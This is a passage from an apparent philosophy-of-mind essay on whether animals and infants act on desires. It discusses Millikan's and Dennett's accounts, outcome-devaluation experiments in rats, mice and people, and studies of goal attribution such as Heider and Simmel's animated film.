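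Millikan therefore accepts something close to Goldie's premise that a desire produces behaviour only through practical reasoning. When that reasoning is missing, Goldie thinks nothing in the cat corresponds to the word "wants", but Millikan thinks there may still be a real state that guides the cat towards the kitchen, for which "wants" is a rough name. If the cat finds the door bolted and prowls round the house looking for another way in, it seems to have a goal that it doesn't yet know how to reach, and "wants" may then be the exact word.

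Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that Millikan cannot distinguish these kinds of state. Artiga argues that her claim about simple representations, combined with the central assumptions of theories like hers, implies that all representations both describe and direct. The wish of the woman who has forgotten her key would then be a pushmi-pullyu state too, and any difference between her and the cat would have to come from something other than the kind of representation involved.

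Habits also raise a difficulty, because Millikan allows learning as well as natural selection to give a state its function. A habit of scratching would therefore have the function of getting the cat indoors whether or not she wants to be in tonight, as it would under Wright's formula. Ward (2026) sets a stricter condition. A directive representation must help to bring about an outcome in a way that is separable from any particular behaviour, because we attribute such representations to explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions vary. A state that could produce only scratching would not meet this condition, however often it had got the cat indoors. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive representations much more sparingly.

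### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we could say what an animal wants without first finding out about its inner states. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares several ways of predicting what something will do. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner is using the "physical stance". Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven, with no idea whether it runs on a spring or a battery, is using the "design stance", which assumes that the thing will work as it was meant to. The "intentional stance" has four steps:

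1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out in the same way what it ought to desire.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett adds rules for the second and third steps. We should attribute to the agent all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will mostly consist of true beliefs. For instance, Malcolm's dog saw the cat run towards the oak and didn't see it swerve, so the dog ought to believe that the cat is up the oak. The basic desires are for things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and we add desires for whatever the agent takes to be a means to them.

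We can apply the method to the cat on a wet evening. She has spent many evenings in the kitchen, so she ought to believe that it is dry and that people open the door when she scratches. She ought to want to be comfortable. We therefore predict that she will scratch, that she will use the window if she sees it open, and that she will stay indoors once she gets in. The method gives us no reason to say that she wants to strip the paint.

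Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He did not think that desires had to resemble sentences. In his example, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer never had a number in mind. Language often makes us state our desires more precisely than we feel them, and Dennett thought this misleads us into treating precise, worded desires as the model for all desires. If so, we should not expect any exact wording to capture what a cat wants.

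### Whether predictive success is too cheap

The obvious objection to this method is that it works on almost anything. Dennett himself applied it to clams, thermostats and lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground. Dennett also considered the lectern in his lecture room. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move.

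Daniel Dennett asked why we shouldn't say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to and believes it is in the best place. He answered that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. An owner makes the same mistake when she decides, after seeing what her cat did, that it only wanted attention.

Clams are harder to dismiss, since we can predict that a clam will stay shut while it "believes" there is danger about. Dennett accepted that the difference between a clam or a thermostat and a person is one of degree. A thermostat's states concern the temperature of a room only because somebody has wired it to a boiler, and with other wiring it could control the speed of a train. If we gave it eyes, knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would become increasingly hard to use for anything except heating rooms, and its states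 would be about heat in an increasingly rich sense. Millikan makes a similar distinction using tortoises. Pulling in the head is an excellent response to danger, but the tortoise responds the same way every time. She reserves "rationality" for animals that can respond differently to the same immediate situation when the wider circumstances differ. A cat would meet this standard if she scratched at the closed door only when somebody was home to hear her.

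Robert Nozick raised a different objection by imagining Martians who knew enough physics to predict all our movements without attributing beliefs to us. Our beliefs might then seem to exist only for observers who are bad at physics. Dennett replied that the Martians could foresee every motion of a stockbroker's finger as he dials to order 500 shares, but would not see that countless other movements, or even another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

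In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) supports this with a definition of a pattern. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row began with ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produced black bars. The computer then added varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is slight, sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer. With enough noise, the list grows until the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is really present in some data if and only if some description of the data is shorter than the item-by-item list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

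He then described a computer program called the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Someone could in principle arrange the cells so that they carry out the calculations of a chess program. We could predict what this arrangement will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells, hundreds of thousands of times. We could also predict it by looking for White's best move, which we can do in our heads, though we may sometimes be wrong.

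"She is trying to get in" summarises a cat's evening. It replaces a long list of movements at the door, the window and the front step, but doesn't cover the minute she spent chasing a moth. Fodor would say that we learn nothing about reality from this pattern unless a cleaner version of it exists among structures in the brain. Dennett thought the pattern could instead arise from many small processes, none of which looks like a desire, if natural selection had favoured animals that behave in this orderly way.

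Dennett's definition allows more than one real pattern in the same data. He imagined two people who both get rich betting on the next dot, one using a simple rule that makes many errors and the other a complicated rule that makes few. Similarly, the cat's owner expects it to try to get in, while her neighbour expects it to scratch whenever it is outside at dusk. On ordinary evenings both would be right. Dennett accepted that when two interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. Predictive success does seem too weak a test here, because the owner and her guest wanted to know why the cat was scratching, and the neighbour's rule predicts the scratching without mentioning any goal.

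Millikan argues that the intentional stance by itself explains nothing. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays, we can infer that Johnny, one of those boys, was born on a weekday, but we have not explained why he was. Similarly, she thinks we explain nothing when we infer that a cat will do the rational thing next because it usually does. She also asks why we should expect the pattern to continue. If the marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper look like the streets round a friend's house in Stockholm, we have no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city unless we suppose that somebody drew it as a map. Millikan says we expect the cat's behaviour to keep making sense because we assume that natural selection designed cats to behave that way.

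Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs and desires, and proposes a stricter test. The test measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern. A system has the pattern to a high degree if a short computer program could interpret it this way. If a cat's owner needed a new rationalisation for each of its movements, her interpretation would presumably do badly on this test.

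### The cat and the baby compared

The three accounts give different answers about what an attribution such as "the baby wants the toy" requires.

| Account | What makes it true | How it could be false | Whether the goal causes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutto | Her activity as a whole is directed at the toy | Her activity is directed at something else, such as the cloth | Not as a separate inner state, since the directedness shows in the activity itself |
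| Millikan | Some state of hers has the function of guiding her to the toy | No state of hers has that function | Yes, if that state guides her movements on this occasion |
| Dennett | Treating her as wanting the toy predicts what she does, across many situations | The predictions fail, or another interpretation does better | What she does can depend on what she wants, without any inner part that corresponds to the want |

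Suppose the baby pulls the cloth only because pulling cloths is fun. All three philosophers could then deny that she pulls it because she wants the toy. Hutto could say that her attention is on the cloth. Millikan could say that she has kept pulling cloths because it is fun, not because it gets her the toy. Dennett could say that we should expect her to pull just as much when the toy is somewhere else. But Willatts's nine-month-olds ignored the cloth when there was nothing on it, which on all three accounts is evidence against the idea that babies pull only for fun.

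Millikan's, Dennett's and Hutto's accounts give different results for a cat that scratches at the door purely out of habit. Suppose she has met the dog in the kitchen and no longer wants to be there, but still scratches at dusk as hard as ever. By Millikan's test, the scratching may still have the function of getting her indoors, because it did so on past evenings. Dennett's method predicts that she will stay away from the door, which is wrong tonight, although the method would have predicted her behaviour correctly all last month. Hutto gives us no obvious way to decide whether she is scratching to get in, since a cat that scratches for that reason and a cat that scratches from habit may behave identically until the door opens.

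Hutto's account helps least with Goldie's charge, because if the cat's wanting consists in the way she acts, it can hardly also make her act that way. Dennett's is more useful than Millikan suggests. He says that people's behaviour can depend on what they want and on nothing else they have in common, which is a claim about what would happen if they wanted something different. A successful prediction for the evening after the dog would therefore be evidence that the scratching depends on what the cat wants.

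## Experiments that separate goals from habits

Outcome devaluation is the laboratory version of the experiment with the frightening dog. Psychologists use rats, levers and food instead of a cat, a door and a kitchen. The rat has its bad experience with the food away from the lever.

### Making rats dislike the food they worked for

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and made a control group ill after they ate the free food. Rats avoid a food if sickness follows it, so each group came to dislike one of the two foods. Finally,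 the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control rats, which disliked the free food. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food they used to get in the box, so neither the sickness nor a dislike of the box explains the difference. Later tests, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two groups' dislikes were about equally strong.

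No rat had ever pressed the lever and then received a food it disliked. So the rats that pressed less must have retained something about which food the lever used to produce, and combined it with what they had learned about that food elsewhere. If pressing had been only a habit, the two groups would have pressed equally, because they had the same history with the lever.

*A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019), a preprint by Perez and Dickinson, reports that researchers have since found the same effect in monkeys and people. In the human experiment, adults drank one of two soft drinks until they wanted no more of it. They then pressed less often on the button that used to deliver that drink, but kept pressing for the other one.

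### One criterion for belief and one for desire

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine turned this reasoning into a definition. As *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains, they hold that a goal-directed action combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that outcome. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* specifies that the outcome must be desirable at the moment of choice. We can put the two criteria like this:

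An action depends on a belief if the animal performs it because it knows that the action produces a certain outcome, and on a desire if the animal performs it because it wants that outcome now.

The criteria closely resemble Davidson's belief-desire schema, and Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that animals which work for rewards can act on beliefs and desires.

Outcome devaluation changes whether the animal wants the food. To test for the belief, experimenters change whether the action produces the food. In contingency degradation, they make the food just as likely to arrive without the action. We can measure what a press contributes by a simple difference:

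> contribution of pressing = P(food if the rat presses) − P(food if it does not)

Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in twenty, and no pellet arrives in any second when the rat doesn't press. The contribution of pressing is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. Now the experimenter also drops a pellet into the box in one of every twenty seconds without a press. The contribution falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, although pressing works as often as before and the rat likes pellets as much as ever. A rat that presses because pressing gets it pellets should then press less often.

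*The three principles of action* describes a harsher version, in which pressing the lever stops the food from coming. A rat that presses out of habit will keep pressing and get no food, but a rat that acts on its knowledge of the consequences will stop.

An animal that passes only one of these tests may not be pursuing a goal. If food always arrives shortly after a light comes on, a rat may walk to the food tray when it sees the light, and stop doing so once it no longer likes the food. But the walking doesn't produce the food, and the rat need not believe that it does.

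### Why the test gives no food

A numerical example shows what devaluation can detect. Suppose pressing a lever yields a pellet half the time, and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. The rat's brain might calculate the value of a press in either of two ways.

It might store a single number for the press and adjust it a little after each one:

> new value = old value + 0.1 × (what the press just brought − old value)

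Half the presses bring 10 and half bring nothing, so after long training the stored value hovers around 5. Alternatively, the brain might keep no value for the press, and calculate one when the rat faces the lever:

> value of a press = chance that it yields a pellet × what a pellet is worth now

This gives 0.5 × 10 = 5. Both methods give the same value, and we couldn't tell from the rat's pressing which it used.

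Now we make the pellets worthless to the rat by making it ill after it eats them, in a place without a lever. The rat has not pressed the lever since, so the stored value is still 5, but the calculated value is now 0.5 × 0 = 0.

| | Stored value of a press | Calculated value of a press |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 5 | 5 |
| After the pellet's value falls to 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After ten more presses that bring nothing | about 1.7 | 0 |

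The last row shows that the stored value also falls during the test, because pressing the lever delivers no pellets. But it falls equally fast in rats that still like pellets, which is why Adams and Dickinson needed a control group. If they had delivered pellets during the test, the stored value would have stayed near 5 in the control rats and fallen towards 0 in the rats that no longer liked pellets. The groups would then have differed even if no rat knew what the lever was for.

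A stored value of 5 contains no information about pellets, since it could have come from sips of water or the company of other rats. If that number produces the pressing, "it presses because it wants a pellet" is a fair guess about the rat's past but doesn't describe a present cause. If the rat instead calculates the value when it acts, how much it wants pellets now affects what it does.

Animals may also mix the two methods. A rat that gave them equal weight would value the press at 2.5 after the illness, and would press less than before but not stop. Computer models of habit often assume such a mixture or a switch between the methods. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, for example, simulates food that is worth 1 during training and −1 after the animal has associated it with poison. This makes the calculated value negative, so the simulated animal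 has a reason not to press the lever.

### Hunger and the experience of eating

Hungry animals work harder for food, but Balleine's experiments suggest that this depends on their having eaten that food while hungry before. In 1992 he trained rats, while they were full, to press a lever for a food that was new to them. He then made them hungry and gave them the lever without any food. Hunger had no detectable effect on how much they pressed unless they had already had a chance to eat the food while hungry.

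Dickinson and Balleine use the term "incentive learning" for the process by which an animal learns what a food is worth to it in a given state by eating it in that state. Similarly, someone who has only eaten olives after a large lunch might not think of them when she is very hungry until she has eaten a few on an empty stomach.

Illness seems to work in the same way. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. Only rats that tasted the sugar again before the test pressed less. The others pressed as though they had never been made ill. If the sugar had simply become a warning of illness, one injection should have been enough to reduce pressing.

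The psychologist Robert Rescorla (not the philosopher Rescorla who wrote about interventions) got a different result. His rats could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another. After one of the foods was followed by a single bout of illness, the rats did less of the action that had produced that food, although they had not tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the disagreement arose from how close each action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get sugar solution, and the other half did the reverse. Immediately after the session, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the final action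 less than the others did, but the initial action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it reduced the initial action but made no difference to the final one.

Balleine and colleagues concluded that the value the rat has learned by tasting controls the earlier action, while a simpler, Pavlovian process influences the action next to the food. In a Pavlovian process, an animal responds to a signal that food is coming, and the response need not depend on knowing what it achieves. If cats resemble rats in this respect, a cat's final step into an open kitchen is weaker evidence of what she wants than the scratching that came before it.

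### When an action turns into a habit

In 1982 Adams tested how repetition affects a goal-directed action. He gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500, then made their food unattractive. When he tested them afterwards, devaluing the food had reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewarded presses but not in those with 500.

Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on how the animal learned it. He thought a well-trained rat forms a habit because it presses the lever at a steady rate and so no longer notices that pressing more gets it more food, not because of repetition itself. If he is right, a short period of training should also produce a habit when the amount of pressing has little effect on the amount of food, and Dickinson reported that it tends to.

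Later experiments support his view that counting repetitions isn't enough. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats that could choose between two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to the value of each food despite extensive training. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson tested whether the variety of food was responsible. They gave all their rats long training and two foods, but some rats earned both foods with different levers, while the rest earned one and got the other free. Only the rats that could choose between levers stayed sensitive to the value of the food they were earning.

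Rats can stay goal-directed through long training. *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* found that rats trained on a sequence of actions for 20 days and rats trained for 60 were equally goal-directed on an overall measure, though devaluation affected the timing of the two groups' movements differently. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less right after having some. But habits can also form in days. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when a lever slid into the box, and rats trained this way were sensitive to devaluation after one session but not after six.

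How often the reward comes may matter too. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats pressed two levers that appeared in turn and produced different foods. After extensive training, devaluation still affected their pressing when food became available about every 90 seconds, but not when it became available about every 15 seconds. Rats on the 15-second schedule had also eaten more of the food, so the researchers ran a further experiment to separate the effect of eating more from the effect of the reward rate.

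In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) reproduced the classic effect of overtraining in 27 mice. They held each mouse's head still so that a microscope could follow individual neurons in later work. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. A drink became available after 30 seconds on average, and the next press collected it, so a mouse that pressed ten times during the wait got no more than a mouse that pressed once at the end. Some mice trained on this schedule for two days and others for seven.

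Each mouse was tested on two days, once after drinking as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for and once after doing the same with the other flavour. It was about equally full both times, but had tired of its usual reward in only one test. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking their usual flavour, while overtrained mice pressed about the same in both tests. Manusky and colleagues then delivered a drink every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

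The researchers also inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, in some overtrained mice. Their pressing then depended again on the drink's value and on whether pressing delayed it, so their brains must still have had the information needed to pursue the drink as a goal. This is a good model of an idle desire, because an overtrained mouse that has drunk its fill of chocolate may prefer vanilla, but this preference may not affect its pressing until someone inhibits that region.

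### Why overtraining has been hard to show in people

Researchers disagree about how reliably overtraining produces habits. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many studies found no habit even after extensive training.

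The human evidence is much weaker than the evidence from rodents. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained adults for one day or three days to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one snack until it lost its appeal. People with one day's training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but people with three days' training did not. De Wit and colleagues later tried to produce habits by overtraining in the five experiments of *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's, and none succeeded. Two other teams, led by Pool and Gera, also failed to repeat Tricomi's result.

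Pool's and Gera's teams found that most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, whether they had trained for one day or three. The teams suggested that one day had already been enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that these participants still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat their winnings at once, and might have been saving them for later. Others might have pressed because they were bored.

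Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested this with money. They trained 107 students for one day or three, then turned one of the two outcomes into a loss, so that nobody had a reason to keep earning it. The amount of training made no difference, and most people behaved as if they were pursuing a goal. Those who kept earning the devalued outcome were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments and found that devaluation had worked less well on the people whose behaviour looked habitual.

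This doesn't show that people have no habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think people can usually override them when they have time. Under time pressure, the same person may respond from habit. Contingency tests haven't settled the question either, and *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans* (2025) reports another negative result. But the experiments with money show how easily a researcher can mistake a desire for a habit, as the cat's owner might if she never checked whether the cat minded the dog.

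### Chicks, signals and the digger wasp

Some animals that look as if they are pursuing food do badly when they have to do something unusual to get it. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick at twice its speed, so a chick could reach the cup only by running away from it. The chicks kept running after the cup and driving it away.

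We would ordinarily say that a chick runs towards food because running gets it there. In Hershberger's runway, however, the chick runs towards the food even when this takes it further away, so its running fails the test for belief. The chick may still want the food, just as a driver learning to reverse a trailer wants to park it even though she repeatedly turns the wheel the wrong way. But the driver soon learns to steer the other way. Until a chick can learn something similar, saying that it runs because it wants the food explains little more than saying that it runs towards food.

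Rats also differ in whether they keep responding to a signal for food they have gone off. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, a lever appears shortly before food, which comes whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach and handle the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the food cup. After limited training, goal-trackers went to the cup less when they had gone off the food, but sign-trackers kept handling the lever. After longer training, sign-trackers responded less to the lever when they had eaten their fill, but in a separate experiment they did not respond less when the food had made them ill.

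The name "goal-tracker" is misleading. These rats respond to the value of the food, but their behaviour doesn't cause the food to arrive, so it cannot show that they know how to get it. The sign-trackers are a clearer example of behaviour that we might wrongly explain by a desire, since anyone watching a rat gnaw the lever might think the rat was trying to get something from the lever.

The best-known story of an animal with no real goal is about the digger wasp. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that he repeated this about forty times with the same result. Philosophers, including Dennett, have used the wasp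 to illustrate behaviour that looks thoughtful but is entirely mechanical.

Fred Keijzer showed in 2013 that retellings of Fabre's wasp story had left out part of what Fabre reported. Wasps from another colony gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in, so the wasp isn't a reliable example of rigid behaviour. We also can't infer that she has a goal, because the story doesn't describe what she would do if she no longer needed the cricket, or if dragging it stopped bringing it nearer to the burrow.

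### Toddlers, toys and cartoons

Whether the baby with the cloth has a goal depends largely on what we mean by "goal-directed". *Goal directedness and decision making in infants* (Kenward, Folke and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes controlling a movement towards a physical target from deciding to pursue that target because of what one wants and knows. Even newborns can direct a movement at a target. Kenward and colleagues wanted to know when children start to make the decision.

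In one experiment, researchers taught two-year-olds to press a button to get an object out of a box, then made the object more valuable to only some of them. After the object disappeared, those children were more likely than the others to press the button to try to get it back. Fourteen- and nineteen-month-olds showed no such difference.

The younger children may not have learned exactly what the button did, or may not have come to want the object more. Or they may have learned what the button did and wanted the object more, but failed to put the two together. Kenward and colleagues could not tell which. Only in the last case would the children have had a desire and a belief that did not combine to produce an action.

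Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) had children touch pictures on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon series. The experimenters then showed one series repeatedly until it became dull. When the pictures no longer played anything, only children aged two to four touched the picture for the fresher series more often. When the pictures did play clips, children from 18 months upwards preferred the fresher series. The youngest children could therefore get bored with a cartoon and respond to this when they saw the results of their choices.

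A later experiment in Cambridge, with 42 children aged three and four, shows that the way a child learns a task can matter as much as her age. Half of the children always saw a red butterfly and a green butterfly together and could touch either. The others saw only one butterfly at a time. Each butterfly played a clip from its own cartoon series after one to five touches, and both groups watched about ten clips from each series. The experimenters then played three clips from one series five times each, brought back both butterflies, and recorded the children's touches for a minute, during which touching played no clips.

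The children who had been free to choose during training preferred the butterfly that played the fresher cartoon. Those who had seen one butterfly at a time touched both about equally. This second group of three-year-olds surely had desires too, and could presumably have told the experimenters which cartoon they wanted. Failing one test shows only that the value of the outcome did not control the response under those conditions.

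We should be similarly careful about the younger children in Kenward's experiment, who had learned to press a single button. But their training can't fully explain why they failed, since two-year-olds passed the same test after the same kind of training. The safest conclusion is that children can act on the current value of an absent outcome by about age two, and that nobody has shown this in infants between six and twelve months old.

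Willatts found that nine-month-olds choose the right cloth, which bears on the belief criterion because it is some evidence that a baby acts on information about which cloth will bring the toy. To meet the desire criterion, we would have to change what the toy is worth to her without letting her pull any cloths. For instance, her father could let her play with the toy until she is bored with it, then put it on the cloth out of reach. If she pulls less than she does for a toy she has not tired of, we would have better evidence that she pulls because she wants the toy. The toy would have to stay out of reach even when she pulled, or she might merely learn during the test that pulling now brings something dull.

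A baby who turns her head away when she is full doesn't provide the same evidence. The spoon is already in front of her, so she may be reacting to the food itself, and she doesn't have to work out what an action will bring.

### Whether an association could do all this

Some psychologists would explain these results without beliefs. The sight of the lever might make the rat think of the pellet, and after the illness that thought might make it feel slightly sick, which could put it off pressing. Association would link the lever, the pellet and the sickness, so the rat would not need to know that pressing produces pellets. Balleine and colleagues accept that something like this happens with the action nearest to the food.

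The earlier action is harder to explain in this way, because it didn't change until the rat had tasted the sugar again. Experimenters can also use a single lever that produces one food when the rat pushes it left and another when the rat pushes it right. The lever would then remind the rat of both foods equally, so the sight of it could not explain a drop in pushes in only one direction. Contingency tests also help, because free pellets change what pressing contributes without making pellets less attractive.

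A psychologist can still say that the rat has an association between pressing and pellets, as many in the field do. But such an association meets many of the requirements that Davidson's schema sets for a belief. It concerns a particular outcome, it changes when the facts about pressing change, and its effect on behaviour depends on how much the rat wants that outcome. If "association" means this, the term is compatible with the claim that the rat acts on what it knows and wants, and may describe how the rat does so.

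### From a represented outcome to a desire

The rat may represent the pellet without desiring it, because a state could be directed at a pellet without being a desire. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* moves quickly from the claim that an action depends on representations of its outcome to the claim that the action is intentional and expresses agency and mental states.

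The experiments partly close this gap, because they separate information about the lever from the value of the food. In the numerical example, the chance of a pellet describes how things are, and the value of a pellet helps determine what the rat does. An experimenter can change either number without changing the other. Millikan required this kind of separation for a desire. A rat shows signs of it when it learns about sickness in one place and about levers in another, whereas her hen's food call shows none.

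The results also fit the action-based theory of desire, and defenders of pleasure-based theories can cite incentive learning, in which food gets its value from the experience of eating it. But if desiring something means judging it good, the experiments do not show that rats desire anything.

A philosopher writing about emotion has raised a more specific difficulty, which applies to appetites too. The argument begins with Michael Smith's view that a goal does two jobs:

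The agent chooses the behaviour because it has information that the behaviour will bring the goal closer (selection), and it normally stops once it registers that it has reached the goal (satisfaction).

When a person has a goal, the same outcome guides their choice of behaviour and ends it. If I want a cold beer, I go to the refrigerator because I think there is beer in it, and I stop looking when I have one. But natural selection could build an animal in which different things guide the behaviour and end it. Such an animal would not be aiming at a single outcome, though its behaviour would usually turn out well.

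Anger is the argument's main example. In experiments on displaced aggression, people work on difficult anagrams while jarring music plays and an irritated experimenter keeps telling them to speak up. An assistant then makes some mistakes in reading and politely tells them that their score is below average. They give her a bad evaluation, although they believe she may lose a summer internship because of it. People don't do this if they weren't provoked, or if they were provoked but the assistant made no mistakes. They seem to direct their anger at someone who is in the way, but an apology from the experimenter may be what would satisfy them. If so, no single outcome explains both whom they attack and when their anger ends.

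Balleine and others (1995) trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for food pellets. When the rats had eaten their fill of ordinary food, they did less of the second action but continued with the first. They did less of the first action once they had tried the pellets while full. Losing the need for food did not by itself reduce the first action, so we might be wrong to say that a hungry rat presses a lever in order to be nourished.

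So the rats' need for nourishment is not a goal that selects and ends the earlier action. The result is still consistent with a more modest goal, getting pellets, since rats work less for pellets once they learn that the pellets are no longer worth having. The argument about emotion doesn't show that an animal has no goal, but it gives us good reason to be careful about which goal we attribute to it, particularly when the behaviour evolved to serve a function the animal knows nothing about.

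### What the experiments mean for Goldie's charge

If Goldie's charge is that an animal's desire does nothing to produce its behaviour, Adams and Dickinson's rats are a counterexample. The experimenters changed the rats' attitude to the food without changing their history with the lever, and the rats' pressing changed. Two-year-olds tested with a button are another counterexample. Neither the rats nor the children had to explain their behaviour, and the rats had no language to do it in. If combining what they knew with what they wanted means they must have been reasoning, then rats reason.

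These experiments also answer the charge that we can attribute a desire to fit whatever an animal does. The experimenters said in advance which rats would press less, and that prediction can fail, as it did for Adams's rats with 500 rewarded presses. Those rats may well have disliked the pellets, but their dislike made no difference to their pressing. The charge is true of them, and it would be wrong to say that they pressed because they wanted pellets.

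It is less clear that the experiments refute someone who says that rats have no desires at all. They show that something in the rat represents the food, changes in value and helps control what the rat does. A critic who accepts this but will not call it a desire has to say what is missing. If the answer is language or a judgement that the food is good, the disagreement is about how to define desire, and more lever experiments will not resolve it. The experiments also do not show that the rat takes the food's appeal as a reason for pressing the lever, which Keil would require.

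Nobody has given the test to the ten-month-old with the cloth or the cat at the door. The results with rats make it reasonable to suppose that a mammal such as a cat can act because of what it wants, so the owner's explanation is worth taking seriously. But the overtrained mice also had wants, and nobody could have told from the lever pressing alone which mice were acting on them.

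## How readily people see goals, and what that shows

Anyone watching the overtrained mice at their levers would probably have said that the mice wanted chocolate. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgements, and some think people make them too easily for their judgements about animals to be reliable.

### Two triangles and a disc

The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a stop-motion film, about two and a half minutes long, in which three cardboard figures (a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc) move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They showed it to three groups of undergraduate women (*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, 1944).

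Heider and Simmel asked the first group, of 34, to write down what happened in the film. Only one woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she slipped into calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight while she takes refuge indoors.

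Heider and Simmel told the 36 women in their second group to treat the figures as people, so their answers show which motives viewers see but not how readily they see them. When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said it was afraid, wanted protection or was getting away from the fight. They agreed less about why the triangles were fighting. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother punishing her two children for coming home late.

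Some of these interpretations depend on the movements themselves. When the large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. If the film runs backwards, the small triangle seems to hit the large one. Other movements are ambiguous. When one figure moves along behind another, the one behind may be chasing or the one in front may be leading. Heider and Simmel showed the film in reverse to a third group, of 44 women, and nine of them clearly said which figure was responsible for such a scene. Four saw the disc and the small triangle chasing the large triangle, and five saw the large triangle leading them. Each woman's choice fitted the character she had given the large triangle. For example, one who saw it leading took it for a businessman showing the others a house.

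Heider and Simmel concluded that we can't tell a motive from a movement alone. The disc could take the same path through the door to hide, to look for something, or because another figure had pushed it. Viewers work out the motive from what happens before and after. The cat's owner does the same when she considers the rain and the hour and decides that the cat is scratching to get in.

### What infants expect

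Infants who are too young to explain anything also seem to expect movements to have goals. Psychologists test this using habituation. They show an infant the same event until she loses interest, then change something and measure how long she looks. If she looks longer at one new event than at another, she presumably finds it more novel or surprising.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method with one-year-olds. The infants watched a small circle on a screen jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. Other infants, who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way, showed no such difference.

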